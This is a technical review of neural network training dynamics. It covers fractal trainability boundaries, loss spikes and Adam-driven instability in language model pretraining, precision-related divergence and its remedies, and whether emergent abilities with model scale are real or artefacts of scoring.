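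The curvature of this loss is 2 − (4π²a/ℓ²) cos(2πx/ℓ). When a/ℓ² exceeds 1/(2π²), or about 0.05, the curvature is negative in places, so the loss is no longer convex. In Liu's experiments, the boundary became fractal near this value. When he multiplied the bowl by ripples instead of adding them, the loss was never convex and the boundary was always fractal.

Non-convexity alone may not be enough to make the boundary fractal. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) studies a non-convex problem in which a product of weights must match a given number. It proves that the starting weights from which gradient descent converges form a region with a smooth boundary, apart from a set of zero area or volume. Adding an L2 penalty makes the boundary fractal. Even without the penalty, at the critical step size, an arbitrarily small change in the starting weights can determine whether training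 ends at a solution or a saddle.

Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, looked for fractal boundaries in a transformer with 95,973 weights, which he trained with Adam to predict characters in Shakespeare's works. The axes were the learning rate of the attention layers and the learning rate of the remaining layers. The boundary's dimension ranged from about 1.54 to 1.98 across different regions and magnifications.

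His boundary groups some runs that did not diverge with those that did. A run counted as converged if its recent loss averaged less than 0.4 of its initial value, was at least 0.1 below its early loss and fluctuated little, so a run that settled at half its initial loss counted as a failure. A dimension close to 2 is also hard to interpret, because an image of random black and white pixels has edges almost everywhere and would give a similar value at every magnification. The results show that outcomes are very sensitive to the learning rates in these regions, but they are weaker evidence of a fractal line between stable and unstable training.

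### How cut-offs move a line

Every diagram needs a rule for when to stop a run and how to classify it, and changing the rule can move the boundary. For example, if a run on the quadratic with c = 10 counts as divergent once its loss exceeds 100,000 times its starting value, the estimated limit on the learning rate is 0.278 for runs of ten steps, 0.206 for 100 steps and 0.2006 for 1,000 steps. The true limit is 0.2. Short runs overestimate it because they end before a slowly diverging loss reaches the cut-off. Kalra and Barkeshli use a cut-off of 100,000 for the loss itself, with starting losses of around 1. Liu varied his cut-off between 10¹² and 10²⁰, and the fractal dimension did not change.

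A time limit can cause slow learning to be counted as failure. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained small transformers on a task in which each string has K possible answers and an extra symbol indicates the correct one. A learning rate counted as successful if all three seeds learned to use the symbol within 50,000 steps. For K = 36, a rate of 0.001 succeeded and 0.002 failed, so he placed the boundary at 0.0014. But he also reports a waiting time of 68,350 steps at 0.002, so a longer limit might have moved the boundary. The boundary can also depend on the number of seeds, since all of them must succeed. If each run has a 90% chance of success, three seeds will all succeed 73% of the time, but 30 seeds only 4% of the time.

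A fixed number of steps can also make large learning rates look better than they are, because at very small rates the weights hardly move before training stops. Lewkowycz and colleagues found the best accuracy in the catapult phase when every run had the same number of steps. When they instead gave every run the same product of steps and learning rate, accuracy in one of their two image networks was about the same at all learning rates up to the maximum. In the other network, the best rates were still above 2/λ₀ after they lowered the learning rate at the end of training.

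Even a boundary that is sharp in the large-system limit can move with training time. In the linear model of *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, a large random weight matrix has to learn a single direction. The network has detected this direction when one eigenvalue, calculated from the weights, separates from the band of eigenvalues produced by the random weights. For a square matrix with σ_W = 1 and a learning rate η below 1, this happens within t steps if (1 − η)^t < 1/2. The boundary is at η = 0.5 after one step, 0.067 after ten and 0.0069 after 100. With unlimited time, every positive learning rate below 1 would succeed.

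The jamming line moves for a different reason. The loss takes longer to reach zero the closer a network is to the line, which Geiger and colleagues identify as critical slowing down, so they draw the line for several time limits. Any finite limit misclassifies some networks that are just large enough to fit the data, but longer runs should bring the line closer to a fixed position.

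## Loss spikes and instability in language model pretraining

A training run can cross a stability limit even when nobody changes its settings, because the weights and the optimizer's internal state keep changing. In language model pretraining, which can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, the usual sign is a loss spike. Most spikes pass within a few steps, but some runs never recover, and engineers have to judge during the run whether it will recover.

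### Brief spikes, slow divergence and outright failure

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training a language model with 300 billion weights, separates narrow spikes from wide ones. Narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm. Wide spikes last longer and can push benchmark scores close to random guessing.

A loss spike may have no measurable lasting effect if the loss recovers. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes two models trained on text mixed with biological sequences and structures. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike had nearly the same loss on held-out data, and later checkpoints continued to improve.

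Other jumps in loss are permanent. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces one in a small model, whose loss never returned to its earlier trend. Training recovered only when it was restarted from the average of three checkpoints from before the collapse.

In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) describe slow divergences, in which a run looks healthy for most of training, then stops improving and gets steadily worse. They call these "time-bomb spikes", although the loss climbs gradually and does not come back down.

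Some of their training runs also failed outright. A model with 162 million weights finished with a loss of 3.7 nats when the peak learning rate was 0.175, but 12.6 nats when it was 0.21. A model that gave all 50,260 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so the failed model was putting high probability on wrong tokens.

### PaLM and K2-Horizon

The best-known early record of loss spikes comes from PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that Google described in 2022. Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues reported about 20 spikes in the paper that introduced the model. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* recounts that Chowdhery's team dealt with them by going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some of the data. The spikes did not recur when the team replayed the same batches from other checkpoints, according to Chen, Somasundaram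 and colleagues, so bad data alone can't explain them.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives a much fuller record, covering six open models. To count spikes, the team compares the loss at each step with the median over the preceding 1% of the run. It measures the difference in units of the typical fluctuation, scaled to match a standard deviation when the noise is bell-shaped. A spike begins when the loss is more than 5 units above the median and ends once it has stayed less than 2 units above it for three steps. Because the unit depends on the local noise, a rise that counts as a spike in a quiet run may not count in a noisy one.

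The count includes branches that engineers abandoned by returning to an earlier checkpoint. A rollback here means a return of more than 250 steps.

| Model (billions of weights) | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on abandoned branches | Share of all spikes in the first 40% | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7 | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7 | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
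| 32 | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36 (4 active per token) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375 (23 active), phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375 (23 active), phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

If spikes were spread evenly, 40% would fall in the first 40% of a run. Only the smallest model's share is far from 40%, and it was the only model whose learning rate fell during pretraining. The team's previous model, *K2-V2* (2025), also had a falling learning rate, and most of its spikes came early. The K2 Team suggests that spikes continue when the learning rate stays high. This is plausible, but the smallest model also had less data and a smaller vocabulary, which might explain the difference.

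The models with 3.7 and 36 billion weights saw the same batches in the same order at the same peak learning rate, yet one had 225 spikes in its final run and the other had 30. Data order therefore doesn't determine the number of spikes. The two models differ in architecture as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

In the final version of the largest model's phase 1, half the spikes lasted four steps or fewer. The worst episodes were on abandoned branches. In one, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. When the run resumed from a checkpoint about 2,100 steps before the spike began, the loss did not spike again at the same point.

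#### A spike that came back

Replaying training can reproduce a spike, as happened in another episode. The loss rose from roughly 0.9 to 18 at around step 199,555, and training restarted from step 199,500. Six later attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within a few steps of that point. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past it, but new spikes appeared later. The run then resumed more than 40 times from step 200,500, and got past the new spikes only after a rollback to step 200,000.

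This is compatible with the PaLM result if a spike requires both particular data and a particular state of the network. A restart 38 steps before the trouble restores nearly the same weights and optimizer state, whereas small differences in the arithmetic have much longer to grow over 3,500 steps. The table also counts every failed attempt again, so the 184 spikes on abandoned branches do not represent 184 separate problems.

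#### Little warning from the gradient

The K2 Team found that the gradient norm, the overall length of the gradient, predicted loss spikes only in the last ten steps before they occurred. In those steps, the odds of a spike rose 1.9-fold in phase 1 and 1.8-fold in phase 2 for each standard deviation by which the logarithm of the norm exceeded its usual level. High values 11 to 100 steps before a spike did not measurably improve the prediction.

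About one step in 2,500 in the final version of phase 1 began a spike. The chance would rise to roughly one in 700 when the norm was two standard deviations above normal, so nearly all alarms triggered at that level would be false. The team also points out that the late rise in the norm may be part of the spike itself.

### How Adam can destabilize a run

Adam, the optimizer in these runs, keeps two running averages for each weight. The first, m, averages recent gradients and retains a share β₁ of its old value at each step. The second, v, averages recent squared gradients and retains a share β₂. Adam then changes the weight by

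−ηm/(√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

Dividing by √v gives longer steps to weights with small gradients. Stability therefore depends on the effective curvature, which is the curvature of the loss after this division. For a single weight, it is the ordinary curvature divided by (√v + ε).

#### The limit with momentum

Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η. Momentum, which averages gradients in m, raises this limit. At the edge of stability, a weight jumps back and forth across the minimum, so successive gradients have opposite signs and mostly cancel in m. This leaves m at (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) of the latest gradient, or 1/19 when β₁ = 0.9. The limit on the effective curvature is therefore 19 times higher, at 38/η.

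Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) give this limit in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, and *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses the same formula. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, write the limit as 2/η, which is equivalent because they include the factor of 1/19 in their definition of effective curvature. In their simplest experiment, which used a single weight with curvature 1, the loss began to spike when η/√v reached about 38. The threshold would be 3.8 for the other common form of momentum, which adds up past gradients instead of averaging them.

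#### Training at the edge

Crossing the limit does not by itself cause a spike. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the whole training set at every step, the effective curvature rose to about 38/η and then stayed there. In *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, Fong and Yang (2026) explain this as feedback. When the effective curvature is above the limit, the gradients grow, which raises v and shortens the steps, and once it falls below the limit, the gradients shrink, v decays and the steps lengthen.

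They also find that the curvature along the gradient's direction matters more than the largest curvature, because high curvature in a direction with almost no gradient does little harm. In networks as large as GPT-2 medium, successive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions for long stretches while the loss kept falling. Their proofs cover general losses without momentum, but only quadratic losses with it.

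#### When the feedback comes too late

According to Bai and colleagues, a spike develops when v reacts too slowly:

1. The loss falls steadily, and the gradients of some weights become very small.
2. With little new gradient to add, v decays. It halves every 693 steps if β₂ = 0.999 and every 14 steps if β₂ = 0.95. The effective curvature rises.
3. The effective curvature crosses the limit. The weights overshoot and the gradients grow, but v keeps falling as long as the squared gradient is smaller than v.
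4. The squared gradient overtakes v. Now v rises, the steps shorten and the effective curvature falls below the limit.
5. The loss comes down again.

A smaller β₂ helps because it makes v decay faster, which keeps v close to the current squared gradient. If a gradient shrinks by 1% per step for 500 steps, √v ends up more than 100 times as large as the gradient with β₂ = 0.999, but only about 1.3 times as large with β₂ = 0.95. With the larger β₂, an instability can therefore amplify the gradient a hundredfold before v starts to rise.

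In the single-weight experiment with β₂ = 0.99, the effective curvature crossed the limit at step 782, but v did not start rising until step 845. At its usual rate of decay, v would have fallen enough in those 63 steps to raise the effective curvature by a further 37%. With β₂ = 0.5 and weaker momentum, v rose quickly enough to track the gradients, and the loss only oscillated.

#### Tests on larger networks

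The same pattern appeared in a transformer with about 10 million weights, which Bai and colleagues trained on artificial reasoning problems. The loss spiked seven times during training. Before each spike, v for some groups of weights decayed by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly equal to β₂, which was 0.999. Retraining with β₂ = 0.9 reduced the spikes. In a smaller network, raising ε to 0.1 at the onset of a spike removed it, because a larger ε limits the size of the steps.

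Bai and colleagues also propose a predictor based on the effective curvature along the gradient. For the transformer, they counted a crossing only if the curvature stayed above the limit for three steps in a row, and this rule matched all seven spikes. However, the rule for each step uses the value at the next step, so it is closer to detecting spikes quickly than to forecasting them.

The largest model Bai and colleagues tested had 187 million weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. It had several spikes at β₂ = 0.999 and fewer at lower values. This supports the mechanism as one cause of spikes, but it can't be the only one, because all the K2-Horizon models used β₂ = 0.95 and still had hundreds of spikes between them. Bai and colleagues have not tracked curvature in models that large, and they expect the shape of the loss and the behaviour of v to interact in practice.

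### Growing logits

Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. A transformer computes one set in each attention head and another at its output, with a score for each token in the vocabulary.

An attention logit is the product of two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. If the weights that produce these lists grow, the logits grow too, and softmax can give nearly all the attention to one position. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists this collapse among the proposed causes of spikes. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues limited the growth of attention logits in all their runs to study the output layer separately. They trained models with 28 million to 1.4 billion weights and provoked instability with peak learning rates of up to 0.3, far above the K2-Horizon models' maximum of 0.0008.

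#### Fast spikes in a few tokens

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found that a small share of tokens accounted for most of the height of a fast spike. Leaving out as few as 0.2% of the tokens removed the major spikes, though it also slowed learning. If 0.2% of tokens have a loss of 100 nats, they add 0.2 nats to the average loss even when the model predicts the rest normally.

In the most extreme case, the text ended in "Command" and the next token was "ery", completing "Commandery". The model gave a score of 782 to the unrelated token "ible", and the loss on that prediction was 610 nats. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7 nats.

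Skipping the batches that triggered spikes delayed the next spikes by only a few steps. These models used RMSNorm, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, without the adjustable multipliers that usually follow it. Adding the multipliers worked better than skipping batches, and almost eliminated fast spikes in five matched pairs of runs.

#### Drift that should be harmless

Slow divergences remained even with the multipliers. They begin with an interaction between Adam and the output layer. For each prediction, the gradient with respect to a token's logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add to zero, so a plain gradient step leaves the average logit unchanged.

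Adam divides the gradients for each token's weights by a different √v, which varies widely between common and rare tokens. For example, gradients of −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 sum to zero, but dividing them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 gives −1, 2 and 2, which sum to 3. Over many steps, this imbalance can make the average score drift far from zero.

In exact arithmetic, the drift would have no effect. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the gradients. For example, scores of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, as do scores of −1,025 and −1,024.

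Most pretraining, however, uses BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds numbers to eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Both −1,025 and −1,024 therefore become −1,024, and the two probabilities both become 0.5. In the 32-bit format FP32, the gap at that size is about 0.0001.

#### Precision and the timing of failure

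Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tested whether rounding causes the divergence by training models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered compute-optimal for that size. They varied only the precision of the output layer. "BF16 mixed" stores weights in FP32 but multiplies them in BF16, while "BF16 true" also stores the output layer's weights in BF16. The table shows how many seeds out of five diverged.

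| Peak learning rate | FP32 | BF16 mixed | BF16 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Not tested | Not tested | 0 |
| 0.003 | Not tested | 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | Not tested | 0 | 5 |
| 0.03 | Not tested | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but those runs stayed stable. Within this length of training, growing logits therefore lead to divergence only when the output layer uses low precision. FP32 also rounds numbers, so a much longer run might still diverge.

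When a model is almost certain of the right token, standard software can round that token's gradient to zero, which also stops the gradients from cancelling. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues repeated the runs at a learning rate of 0.1 with a corrected softmax that avoids this second error. With BF16 true, all five runs still diverged, though later. With BF16 mixed, none diverged, even though rounding errors in the logits kept growing. Those errors therefore weren't enough to cause divergence by themselves in BF16 mixed, and the two kinds of rounding may act together.

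#### Replacing Adam in one layer

As a fix, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues propose training the output layer by stochastic gradient descent with momentum (SGD) and keeping Adam for the rest of the network. SGD doesn't rescale each weight's update separately, so the gradients still cancel and the average score doesn't drift. This change prevented slow divergence in the 28-million-weight models and in models with 404 million weights trained on 96 billion tokens.

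Using SGD in the output layer also helped with fast spikes. At 404 million weights, runs with Adam alone failed at peak learning rates of 0.175 and above, while runs with SGD in the output layer stayed stable up to 0.3, the highest rate tested. The method needs strong momentum (0.99 worked better than 0.9). With BF16-true precision, its loss was noticeably higher than that of the other remedies. At 1.4 billion weights, it gave a lower training loss than Adam alone, but that comparison used a single seed.

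### What each remedy changes

The common remedies act at different places in training, so one may fail against a spike that another would prevent.

| Remedy | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Lower β₂ or larger ε | The length of Adam's steps |
| QK-norm | Queries and keys, before they produce attention logits |
| z-loss | The training loss |
| Centring | The output layer's weights, after each step |
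| SGD in the output layer | The optimizer for that layer |
| Soft-capping | The output logits themselves, which it keeps within fixed bounds |
| Gradient clipping | The length of the gradient, before Adam uses it |
| Rollback | The weights and the optimizer's state |

**QK-norm** rescales each query and key to a standard size. If each has 128 entries with a mean square of 1 after rescaling, an attention logit can't exceed √128, or about 11.3, before any adjustable multiplier is applied. QK-norm doesn't directly affect the output logits.

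The PaLM paper introduced the z-loss, which adds a penalty of λ(log Z)² to the training loss, where Z is the sum of e raised to each output logit and λ is usually 0.0001. Adding a constant to every logit changes log Z by that constant, so the penalty keeps the logits from drifting freely together. With this λ, the penalty is 0.01 when log Z is 10 and 100 when log Z is 1,000.

**Centring** removes the same drift directly. After each step, it subtracts the average output weights across all tokens from each token's output weights, which makes the average logit zero. In the 28-million-weight runs, centring, the z-loss and SGD all kept rounding errors small and prevented slow divergence. They differed more in how well they protected against fast spikes. At 404 million weights, runs with centring began to fail at a learning rate of 0.21, and runs with the z-loss at 0.25.

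**Gradient clipping** shortens the whole gradient when its length exceeds a set value, which was 1.0 in the K2-Horizon runs. This limits the effect of one extreme batch, but it does not change the overly small gradients that start the decay of v. The largest model still had spikes in both phases, although clipping took effect on about 1.5% of its steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2.

The K2 Team also changed RMSNorm so that it rescales smaller groups of numbers separately. In the 32-billion-weight model, this lowers the largest possible value of a rescaled number from about 72 to 36. The team credits the change with better stability, but the 7-billion-weight model needed 43 rollbacks with it, while the smallest model needed only three without it.

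Removing suspect data gives conflicting results. *Every FLOP Counts* describes a system that cancels the update when it detects a spike and returns the data to a later batch at random, which improved benchmark scores. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found that skipping batches only delayed the instability, but they used far higher learning rates. Skipping a batch may be enough if the network is only briefly vulnerable, but at an extreme learning rate the next unusual batch can set off another spike.

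The frequency of loss spikes is a poor measure of how well training went. At a learning rate of 0.15, models with 404 million weights trained with Adam alone spent 0.085% of their steps in spikes and finished with an average loss of 3.92. Adding the z-loss changed the share of steps in spikes to 0.106%, a difference within the margin of error, but lowered the final loss to 3.21.

### Whether a spike is a transition

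A loss spike can be treated as a phase transition only if some order parameter has one settled value before the spike and another after it. The training loss doesn't qualify when it returns to its earlier course, and the matching checkpoints in *BioMatrix* show no sign that anything else changed. The network briefly leaves its usual state and then returns to it.

Adam on a single weight shows what could serve as an order parameter. If the loss has curvature λ, Fong and Yang's equations imply that the minimum is stable only when η is below 38ε/λ, for β₁ = 0.9. Above that learning rate, there is a repeating cycle in which the weight jumps between two points on either side of the minimum, each at a distance of

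η/38 − ε/λ.

This distance is zero at the threshold and grows continuously from there, so the change is a bifurcation, which does not require a large system. With λ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the threshold is a learning rate of 0.00000038. Ordinary learning rates are far higher, so Adam is past the bifurcation from the start on this loss. The spikes in Bai and colleagues' experiment are large swings within that one regime, and the network does not enter a new phase with each spike.

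Permanent divergence is different because whether it occurs depends on a control parameter. In the precision experiment, the learning rate determines whether the loss stays near its best value. For BF16 mixed precision, the boundary lies between learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1. Like many hyperparameter boundaries, it depends on the length of training, since shorter runs ended before the damage appeared.

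A spike can accompany a lasting change in the network even if the loss recovers. A catapult, for example, leaves the network in a flatter region. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* gives an example with only two weights, in which the loss rises tenfold within two steps and the weights then settle just inside the stability limit. It is not yet known whether spikes in large pretraining runs are catapults, crossings of Adam's limit or escapes to a different valley. Measuring the ordinary curvature before and after a spike would help, because a catapult lowers it, whereas Adam can recover just by raising v.

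The slingshot effect is another possible case. Vimal Thilak and colleagues described it in 2022 as a pattern in which training loss spikes and then recovers, and they connected it with grokking. A network that starts to generalize around the time of a spike may keep its higher test accuracy after its training loss recovers. But the timing alone doesn't show that the spike caused the generalization.

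Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues report that two groups have since traced slingshots to the rounding of gradients when a network is almost certain of the right answer. In FP32, this happens when the correct answer's logit is about 17 above the rest. Networks that fit a small arithmetic table perfectly can reach that point, but ordinary text is rarely so predictable, which may be why one of the groups found abnormal logit growth in language models but no slingshots. Training the same arithmetic networks with a corrected softmax would test whether grokking still occurs at the usual time without the spikes.

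Both lasting and temporary changes in ability can also occur without showing up in the loss curve. At one checkpoint during the later training of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, scores fell by about 28 percentage points on a general-knowledge benchmark and by 15 on a mathematics benchmark. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint.

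## Sudden gains with model scale

A sudden gain with model scale is a difference between separately trained models of different sizes, unlike grokking or a loss spike, which happens while a single network trains.

### How a scaling plot is built

To make a scaling plot, researchers take a family of models that differ mainly in size, give them the same test, and plot each score against the number of weights or the amount of training computation. They count computation in FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, because each model is often several times as large as the one before.

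Large gaps in size between models can make a smooth rise look like a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeats a well-known example from 2022, in which a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The last step looks like a jump on a plot, but it covers a 13-fold increase in size with no model in between. The odds of a correct answer grew about sevenfold per doubling of size between the first two models and less than threefold per doubling between the last two, so by that measure progress was slower over the apparent jump than before it.

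### The 2022 evidence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. It calls these abilities emergent and describes the change as a phase transition. Scores typically stay close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. According to the paper, extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this rise.

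The best-known evidence in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a set of eight plots covering five model families. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs did much better. On a test of word meaning in context, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models failed, and PaLM succeeded only at 540 billion weights.

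According to Wei and colleagues, the size at which an ability appears can vary between model families. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat random guessing, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near it. Better training data may be one reason. On six tasks where scores rose suddenly, they also found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling as models grew, even among small models whose scores were still close to random.

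### The effect of the metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most sudden gains come from the way researchers score answers. A model's chance of choosing the right token may rise smoothly with size, while the test gives credit only for answers that are entirely right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer, this is 11% when p = 0.80, 60% when p = 0.95 and 90% when p = 0.99.

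To connect this with size, Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights N. If the loss is (c/N)^a, with c and a positive constants, the accuracy on complete answers is

A = exp(−L(c/N)^a).

This curve is a crossover, with no jump or corner, for answers of any length. For accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss per token has to fall 22-fold, whatever the length of the answer. That requires a model 22 times larger if a = 1, and about 480 times larger if a = 0.5. Longer answers therefore move the rise to larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis, much as a smaller starting value delays a logistic rise during training without shortening it.

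Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring. When they used token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer, the sudden gains became gradual.

Small test sets can also hide weak abilities. A model that gets each of five tokens right 30% of the time produces a fully correct answer 0.24% of the time, so on 100 questions it would most likely score zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

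They also examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified in it appeared under one of two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the correct option has the highest probability. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics.

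The alternative scoring also has problems. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is one token away from the correct sum but wrong by 7,000. They also object to using a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Some tasks, including French-to-English translation, show sudden gains even under metrics that give partial credit.

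For arithmetic, the metric argument removes the need to assume a sudden change inside the model. The gain in complete answers is still real, since a person who needs correct sums has little use for a model that gets 11% of them right.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some sudden gains that remained under continuous measures, which suggests that the metric is not the whole explanation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. They plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size.

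All the models were trained on the same mixture of text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. Under these conditions, models with equal loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 test sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four contain exam questions and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese.

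For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, and the threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but a model can improve it without knowing any answers. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the same one averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The models did no better than 0.75 until their loss reached the threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's sudden gains were gradual, but some of that gradual improvement could also have happened without the models knowing more answers.

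Scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2, so the threshold is a bend in the curve rather than a jump. An experimenter chooses a model's size and the length of its training, and the loss depends on both, so loss is not a control parameter in the usual sense. An early checkpoint of the 32-billion-weight model and a late checkpoint of the 1.5-billion-weight model can have the same loss, so the plot merges changes during training with differences between sizes. The plot does show that the apparent minimum model size for an ability depends on training, since even the smallest of the three models scored above chance on MMLU once its loss was low enough.

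With the amount of data fixed, Du and colleagues convert a loss threshold η into a model size. If the loss is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the lowest loss that any size can reach, the ability appears at

N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α).

The result is very sensitive to η. With α = 0.1, a threshold 10% closer to L∞ requires a model 2.9 times as large, so a small error in the estimated loss threshold causes a large error in the predicted model size.

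Other experiments support using loss as the axis, within limits. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small transformers of different sizes acquired each of several recall abilities at nearly the same loss, though the smallest model was an exception for one ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same correspondence, but only for models trained on the same data, because losses on different collections of text aren't comparable.

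### Two groups of results at the same size

Most scaling plots show one model at each size, so they don't show how much the result depends on the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measures this by training hundreds of small transformers at each size.

For their main task, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the size by changing either the number of attention heads per layer or the number of layers. The training examples had the digits in reverse order and markers for their positions, which make it easier to learn a method that works at any length. For a second task, they trained 250 networks at each size to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60.

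At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that solved most of the longer problems and those that solved very few. As the networks for addition grew, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high. But the share of networks with an accuracy above 20% and the average accuracy of those networks both rose gradually, except for one jump between two and three layers.

Plotting one run per size can therefore make a gradual change in the chance of success look like a sudden gain. Suppose the chance is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five sizes. One run at each size gives a single jump from failure to success 57% of the time, though not always at the same size. Nearly all the other plots go down at least once. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because it gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found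 one seed number whose curve jumps and another whose curve is close to a straight line.

The counting task also produced a U-shaped curve, in which average accuracy first fell and then recovered as the networks became wider at a fixed depth. Networks with accuracy above 50%, counted here as successful, improved steadily throughout, so the dip came from a lower chance of success.

#### A continuous error measure

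Exact-match scoring alone could split the networks into two groups. For a 40-token answer, per-token probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 give accuracies of 1.5%, 67% and 96%, so modest differences between networks would push their scores towards 0% or 100%. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the loss on the worst token in each answer and averaged it over all answers. The addition results still had two peaks, but in the counting task the failed networks spread out into a broad hump.

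This is good evidence against a pure scoring effect, though a continuous score doesn't completely rule one out. The formula p^L is also continuous in p, and any curved rescaling can sharpen or blur a peak in the distribution of scores. If no network scores within a certain range, that range stays empty after rescaling, so a clear gap between the groups is stronger evidence than two overlapping peaks.

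#### The smallest size that can succeed

In the addition task, the successful group of networks appeared abruptly, when networks reached three layers or two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. The counting task had a similar limit. Networks with one layer were almost perfect on sequences as long as those in training, but all of them, however wide, failed on longer ones.

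Networks can succeed at sizes smaller than the one at which success becomes the most common result, so someone who trained one network at each size would probably overestimate the minimum size needed.

#### Pretrained language models

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took pretrained Qwen2.5 models and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then continued training the models on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 random reinitializations per mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the mixtures used with the larger model.

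In the model with 0.5 billion weights, most runs scored near zero when MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data. When their share was 10%, the runs split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored 25%, the level of random guessing, or higher. When their share was above 20%, every run scored near or above 25%. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached that level in every run with a share of only 10%.

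The two groups at 10% also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss had one smooth peak, so the split was specific to MMLU.

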